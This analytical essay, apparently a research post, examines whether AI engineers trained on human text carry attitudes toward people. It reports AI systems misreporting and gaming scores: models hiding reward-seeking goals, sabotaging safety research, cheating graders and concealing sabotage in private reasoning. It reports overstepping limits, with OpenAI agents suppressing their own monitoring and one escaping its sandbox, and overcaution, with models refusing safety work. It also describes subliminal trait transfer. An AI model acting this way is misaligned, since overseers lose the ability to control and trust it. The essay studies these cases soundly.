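| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversation | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversation | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
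| Insecure code that users asked for | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | Near zero |

Training on good conversations afterward removed nearly all the misalignment, whereas mixing them into the training data mostly hid it. The results for code that users had asked for also depend on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time after the same training. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* adds that results on the standard test vary with the length of its questions, which explains much of the disagreement over whether mixing in good examples works.

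The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be only loosely related to the flaw in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave good answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. An engineering AI would encounter such cues constantly, because nearly every request it receives resembles its training data. Developers who tested it in ordinary conversation could conclude that it treats people well, even if it treats them badly during engineering work.

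### Learning to cheat

Developers would not choose to train an AI on insecure code, but they may unknowingly reward it for cheating. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether rewarding cheating has the same effect. According to Evans, they gave a Claude model the kind of reinforcement learning that normally makes it good at programming, but it could get a high score on some tasks without doing all the work. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming.

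When someone asked about its goals, for example, the model reasoned in writing that its real goal was reward, that people wouldn't like this, and that it should give them another answer. It then said it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research. This sabotage attempt is the most direct evidence that misconduct in ordinary engineering can carry over into alignment work.

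Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the result at the UK's AI Security Institute with publicly downloadable models. They gave the models programming problems that could be passed with any of three cheats. In one version, they described the cheats in the instructions and told the models not to use them. In the other, they first trained the models on roughly 70,000 artificial documents about the cheats, such as invented blog posts and research papers.

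Every model learned to cheat in the first version, and two of the four did in the second. Misalignment was much less consistent. The researchers measured it by averaging the rates of bad behaviour on six tests, and the most misaligned models scored between 4.0% and 6.4% after the first kind of training. One run of a 7-billion-parameter model reached 12.8% after reading the documents, mostly because it framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test, compared with 39% in another run of the same model. Some of the largest model's results hardly changed, and its score fell when the team accidentally combined the two versions.

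Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had already found that a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks gave no misaligned replies to their 44 questions, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Results from Apollo Research also indicate that reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward more strongly as training goes on, even against its developers' intentions.

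In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on many of the company's own training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model did serious harm to other people's computer systems to get a better score, which it had never done before it learned to cheat. But it behaved well when nothing seemed to be grading it, and the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research.

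This model looks less malicious than the one trained on insecure code. It seems to harm people only when they get in the way of a high score. An engineering AI with no concern for people might act more like this, and a test made up of questions about dinner parties and boredom would not detect this behavior.

### Owls in the numbers

Training data with no visible connection to people or bad behaviour can still carry traits from a teacher model to the student that learns to imitate it, an effect that Evans and his colleagues call subliminal learning. According to VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning*, these traits can include misalignment. Developers who train an engineering AI on such data might therefore not avoid all these problems.

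Qureshi (2026), summarizing the 80,000 Hours interview, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any number with a known link to owls, but a student model trained on the remaining sequences came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model, and so shared the same pretraining.

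A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that learning to like owls changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Its output for some prompt then changes by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how sensitive the output is to each parameter. A student that starts from the same parameters and learns to match this output changes by about *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the size of the training step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

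Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*|*J*Δ|²

The result is never negative, so any prompt on which the two models differ pulls the student a little towards the teacher, even if the prompt asks only for numbers. A student that starts from different parameters has different sensitivities and isn't guaranteed to move the same way.

Someone who wanted to keep human designs out of an engineering AI's training data might have a general-purpose language model write millions of circuits instead. If the AI started from the same base model, the circuits could pass on the language model's attitudes along with its engineering. An ordinary program that generates random circuits would have no attitudes to pass on. Tan and colleagues found early signs that their instructions can also block this transmission.

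Checking each training example separately can also fail because examples that are harmless individually can have a harmful effect together. Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless answers to personal questions, such as its favourite soup or composer. Every answer matched Adolf Hitler's biography, but none of them identified him. After training, the model called itself Hitler and expressed his political views, which were not in the examples.

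### What the models had already read

That result was possible only because the model had been trained on text about Hitler. Betley and colleagues also made a model malicious by fine-tuning it on numbers such as 666 and 911, which are sinister only to someone who knows what people associate with them. The toxic persona comes from text that people wrote about bad characters. All the language models in these experiments learned from human text before their narrow training, and in such models, how they do technical work is linked to their attitudes to people.

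Google's chip placement agent had no text about villains to learn from. A more capable AI engineer trained only on circuits and physics would also have no villains to imitate, so it should learn little from bad examples except bad engineering.

Reward-seeking may be harder to avoid, because a system can learn that exploiting a flaw in its simulator raises its score even if it has never read about people. Subliminal learning doesn't depend on human text either, since researchers have seen similar effects in tiny neural networks. Nobody has built a highly capable AI engineer without human text, so it is still unknown whether one would stay indifferent to people or come to treat them as obstacles.

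## What AI systems in use show

Most AI systems now used for advanced technical work learned from human text. The main exceptions are systems built for a single domain, such as AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold. These come closest to the engineer that Yudkowsky and Cotra discussed, and they are still the best tools for a few jobs.

### Specialists and generalists

Narrow systems still appear to be better than language models at board games and at predicting the shapes of proteins. Both fields suit them unusually well, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and laboratories had measured well over 100,000 protein structures before AlphaFold learned from them. In each field the answer also always takes the same form, either a move or a set of atomic coordinates, so nobody has to explain a new assignment to the program.

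Specialist AI systems have largely lost their lead in formal proof. In 2024 DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with help from AlphaProof, a system that had practised writing proofs in the language of the proof checker Lean. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, general models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard. They read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit.

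General models have since done much harder work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists what one model did before its release in November. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different restrictions on its use. It formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting a human proof so that a computer can check it. It also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A company announcing a product will list its successes, but Anthropic knows whether the same model did all of this work.

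Developers have several reasons to prefer general models. An electronic device needs a circuit, software and parts that can be bought, and a model that specialized in circuits could supply only the circuit. Training many specialists could also cost more than training one general model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model costs $1 billion to train and a specialist costs $100 million. A company that sells to 23 professions would spend $2.3 billion on specialists, and would still need people to translate each customer's request for the models.

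This evidence shows that developers find it cheaper to leave knowledge of people in a model than to keep it out, but not that proving theorems or designing devices requires that knowledge. Nobody is known to have spent a comparable amount on a model trained without human text, so the success of general models is little evidence of how good such a model could become.

Developers restrict what users can get from general models on some topics, but they don't remove the models' knowledge of those topics. When Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced an earlier version in June, queries on some sensitive topics went to a less capable model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A chip designer who never triggers the restriction is still working with a model trained on text about viruses, marriages and office politics.

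### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two such well-informed agents at OpenAI weakened their own monitoring during routine engineering, according to the company's account, published in October and described in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The monitor watches agents inside OpenAI for signs of misalignment and alerts the staff. Both agents considered whether to keep this safeguard, and both took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

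Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, gives more detail. An agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol was turning employees' feedback into tests. A researcher had told it not to post in the company's chat system while searching there. When the monitor stalled, the agent first decided that this instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent it had given part of the job agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts suppressed. It told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

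The other agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, had to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it loosened this instruction, telling the subagent to do whatever was appropriate to the reference code. Both agents read the looser wording as permission to remove the monitor. The user later asked Astra directly whether it had removed the monitor, and it said it had not.

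One reading is that the agents thought too little about what people wanted. OpenAI suggests that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps working when it should stop and ask. The company had already noticed that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and it found that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.

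Delegation makes this worse, because an instruction can lose force each time one agent restates it to another. If a requirement survives each handover with a probability of 95%, its chance of surviving ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. Weakened instructions may be part of the reason. That explanation fits the Astra case well but the Sol case poorly, because the agent in the Sol case had already reached the right answer and had a subagent repeating it.

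The other reading is that the agents had aims of their own, which monitoring might obstruct. Avoiding oversight would help with almost any aim, and haste doesn't easily explain Astra's false denial. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. But the company was looking for missing monitors, and the news would not have covered an agent that carelessly left an unnecessary one running. According to Zorz, neither agent was attacking anything, and the published accounts don't describe either of them using its freedom for anything except the assigned work.

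An agent could also openly aim to finish the assignment it was given, whatever anyone else wants. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an OpenAI model that found a real way to speed up the training of a small language model. It was told to report the results only in the company's chat system, but the public project it was working on asked contributors to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around the restrictions on its sandbox to submit them there. Earlier models had given up on that step.

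That model must have known that somebody had closed the sandbox on purpose. It resembles the reward-seeking model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained, which harmed people only when they got in the way of a high score. The consequences can be serious even without malice. SiliconANGLE reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

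OpenAI has not determined whether the agents' behavior reflects carelessness or a tendency to evade monitoring. It plans to compare pairs of similar tasks, rerun agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine their activations. A pair might consist of one program with a safety monitor and another with a harmless usage counter, where the reference version has neither the monitor nor the counter. If agents removed the monitor in 12 of 200 runs and the counter in 11 of 200, they would probably be careless about anything that didn't match the reference version. If they removed the counter only once, they would seem to treat oversight differently.

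The accounts published so far fit excessive persistence somewhat better than a hidden plan, though the denial is evidence against any innocent explanation. Under either explanation, the agents failed even though they had considered the people they worked for. They asked whether the monitor should stay and chose an answer that let them finish.

An engineering AI without a model of humans might have done no better. If it had never learned why people watch AI systems, a monitor that wasn't in the reference version would look like a leftover component, and removing it would seem like good engineering. The AI would be less able to lie convincingly about the removal, but that would help only if somebody asked.

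### AI as an alignment researcher

Anthropic has tested AI agents on alignment research itself. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine Claude agents that worked in parallel on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The problem stands in for the one people will face if they have to supervise AIs smarter than themselves. The researchers scored each solution by the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

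PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher is the weak model's accuracy, the student is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If the teacher is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it is 79.4%. Two of the researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

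The main dataset recorded which of two chat replies was better, so the research was about human preferences. But the agents could treat those preferences simply as labels to predict. People had chosen the problem, collected the preferences and written the formula for measuring success.

The agents had many ideas that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method estimated how likely the weak model was to be wrong about each example, then combined that estimate with the strong model's own opinion. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but not code. When the researchers applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, the result improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they failed to bring out what the model knew.

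The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics test, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. In the coding test, they ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the weak supervisor irrelevant. They also changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which labels were correct. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new exploits.

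A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested each one with about half an hour of training. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

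closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the *n* benchmark results, which is the *n*th root of their product. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed while neglecting one aspect of a problem. They also had to preserve the model's general abilities.

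The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user's mistaken belief. For all ten problems, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which the team collected human ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers.

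Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap on a behavioural audit of the same ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model.

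The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. One planned to build training data that imitated a test and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight produced a leading method. These eight cases are a small example of what Kumar and Garrabrant feared, a designer that shapes its work to get past the reviewer, although the reviewer here was another AI.

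These studies cover only the measurable part of alignment research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The company's system cards, which describe its safety tests of new models, give more cautious assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 rates the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 adds that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

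The estimate and the system cards are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would speed up by a factor of only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

This is only a rough check, because the share of work Claude led differs from the share of time people saved.

Another experiment at Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses what to do next in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, its success rate at difficult points rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* explains that the test used moments just before a researcher made a wrong choice, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than researchers. Anthropic also warns that Claude hasn't yet shown "research taste",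 a sense of which problems are most worth working on.

Wen and colleagues question whether such taste is necessary, because trying many different ideas may produce equally good results. That may be true of finding a method once the target is fixed, but choosing a target that would be good for people requires somebody to judge the results by something other than the score.

### Do models question alignment work more than other work?

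*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Some tasks had ordinary goals, such as improving a model's mathematics. Others concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or less likely to report people wrongly to the authorities. Two models from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, refused the safety tasks much more often than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did.

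The reasons the models gave were answers to the purpose question. They sometimes argued that self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances, or that an AI should be able to report wrongdoing. At other times they objected that an AI shouldn't help to train itself, or that changes to a product used by the public needed human approval. Developers might welcome only some of these objections.

Whether the models refused depended on the goal of the research. Many of the tasks involved changing the model that was doing the work, so the refusals could have been self-defence, but the overall refusal rate stayed the same when Souly and colleagues made a different model the subject. They had chosen the safety goals partly because earlier versions of these models had reacted to them in unusual ways, so the difference is probably smaller for safety research in general. The published accounts of Anthropic's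 automated researchers mention cheating but no refusals.

The models could also question harmless tasks. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format some text because it described the test scenarios, saying it didn't want to assist with research involving deception. It also objected to a tool that would make models report, during a test, that they were in real use. After a researcher wrote a page of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help, but Opus 4.5 still refused.

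A model may also consider the wider implications of a task and do it anyway. Opus 4.5 refused somewhat less often when it was allowed to reason before acting. In some of that reasoning, it considered refusing, then decided that it was overthinking the wider implications and should just do the task.

By April 2026 the refusals had almost disappeared. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests with 297 scenarios, in which the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview refused almost none of the safety tasks. Neither round of tests found a model that sabotaged the research of its own accord, although Kirk, Souly and colleagues add in the full paper that all the models in the newer round sometimes completed tasks only partly.

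The newer models objected to difficult or sensitive research less often than the older ones. If such research inevitably made capable models question its purpose, the newer models should have objected at least as often. How often a model acts on such questions therefore seems to depend heavily on how its developers trained it, as well as on the subject. Refusal rates can't show whether the newer models stopped questioning the purpose of the research or still questioned it without acting on their answers.

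The testers also gave each model a record in which another model had begun to sabotage the research, to see whether the model being tested would continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, it discussed sabotage in its private reasoning but presented the work as innocent in its messages to the user. The Institute doesn't know why, but the results show that a model that never refuses safety work is not necessarily a more reliable researcher.

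The models may also behave differently because they recognise the tests. UK AISI found that all the models it tested in April could, when asked, tell its scenarios from real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2: in 43% of audit transcripts, signs inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, so a low refusal rate in a test is only weak evidence of how models behave in a real laboratory.

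### Karnofsky's test

In 2023 Karnofsky named an observation that should move Soares towards his own view, that AI can do good alignment research without dangerous reflection. The conditions appear near the end of *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. AIs would have to do "some really useful alignment-related research" despite some combination of three facts:

- Developers trained them by methods basically similar to those of early 2023, meaning next-word prediction with some training on human feedback, or something not much further from that than the Bing chatbot was from GPT-3.
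- At least some of them still seem silly in important ways, or show few signs of reflecting or of reconciling conflicting goals.
- "We're all still here."

Karnofsky also defined "really useful" to mean that an AI, or an easily identified set of AIs, is in some sense the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as the 20th percentile of a list he gave. The list has about a dozen entries, including interpretability work from Anthropic and Redwood Research and several essays on alignment theory. He judges a paper against the others that exist when it appears, so the standard rises as the field advances.

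He added a condition to exclude empty successes. The paper must suggest an ability to "truly wrestle with the alignment problem" and push past the frontier of research, and must not depend on "a weird trick".

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AIs are the top contributor | Met for the methods and experiments; people chose the problems and the measures of success |
| The paper reaches the 20th percentile | Arguably met |
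| The work wrestles with the problem and is not a trick | Doubtful |
| Training resembles that of early 2023 | Partly; developers now use far more reinforcement learning |
| The AIs seem silly or show few signs of reflection | Mostly met, as far as anyone can tell |
| Everyone is still here | Met |

The April study is the best candidate. Its agents proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings with little human direction, on a problem that alignment researchers care about. Karnofsky's list includes a paper by Collin Burns, who helped develop a method for finding what a model treats as true from its activations alone. One of the agents' best solutions, with a PGR of 0.93, adds several steps to that method. Improving on a listed paper is some evidence that the agents' work is of comparable quality, though having the original idea was probably harder.

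AI agents have therefore come close to meeting the test for research with a clear score. This should count somewhat against a strong version of Soares's view, which holds that even this much progress would require an AI to reconsider its goals. The agents got past points where their instructions didn't cover the next step, and the published accounts describe no agent that adopted a new aim. Nobody has yet shown a comparable result for research without a clear score.

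Soares could reply that the agents never faced the kind of difficulty he meant. After every experiment, they could see on a leaderboard whether they were getting closer, so they could make progress without asking what the research was for. The people who built the leaderboard had to ask that. People also decided that the exploits the agents found didn't count as solutions, and changed the environment.

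He might also dispute that the work is useful enough. In his comments on the test, he wrote that many people put hope in alignment work he thinks is "obviously hopeless", and that he was less optimistic than Karnofsky about getting a clear signal. He could point out that one of the agents' top methods recovered 78% of the gap between two small models but made no measurable difference to a production model. Anthropic itself calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

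The cheating gives him another argument. Agents that look for weaknesses in a scoring system are removing obstacles to a high score, which is one of the habits he expects useful researchers to have. They did little harm, but he could say this is because they are still weak and worked in closed environments. OpenAI's agents, which had more freedom, weakened the systems that monitored them. A defender of Karnofsky's view would answer that this looks like narrow persistence, and that an AI can pursue a high score without examining what it wants.

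Karnofsky foresaw this kind of disagreement. He wrote that if he found the papers impressive and Soares did not, each of them would think events had supported his own view. He also said he would move towards Soares's view if AIs became frequent lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* while nothing comparable appeared in alignment. The two Anthropic studies make it harder to say that nothing comparable has appeared, but only if measurable research counts.

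A more decisive test would give the AI no score. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, which leaves automated researchers with nothing to optimise. Like Alice after she had decoded the last neuron, an agent studying such a failure would have to work out what the earlier measurements were for before it could decide what to measure next.
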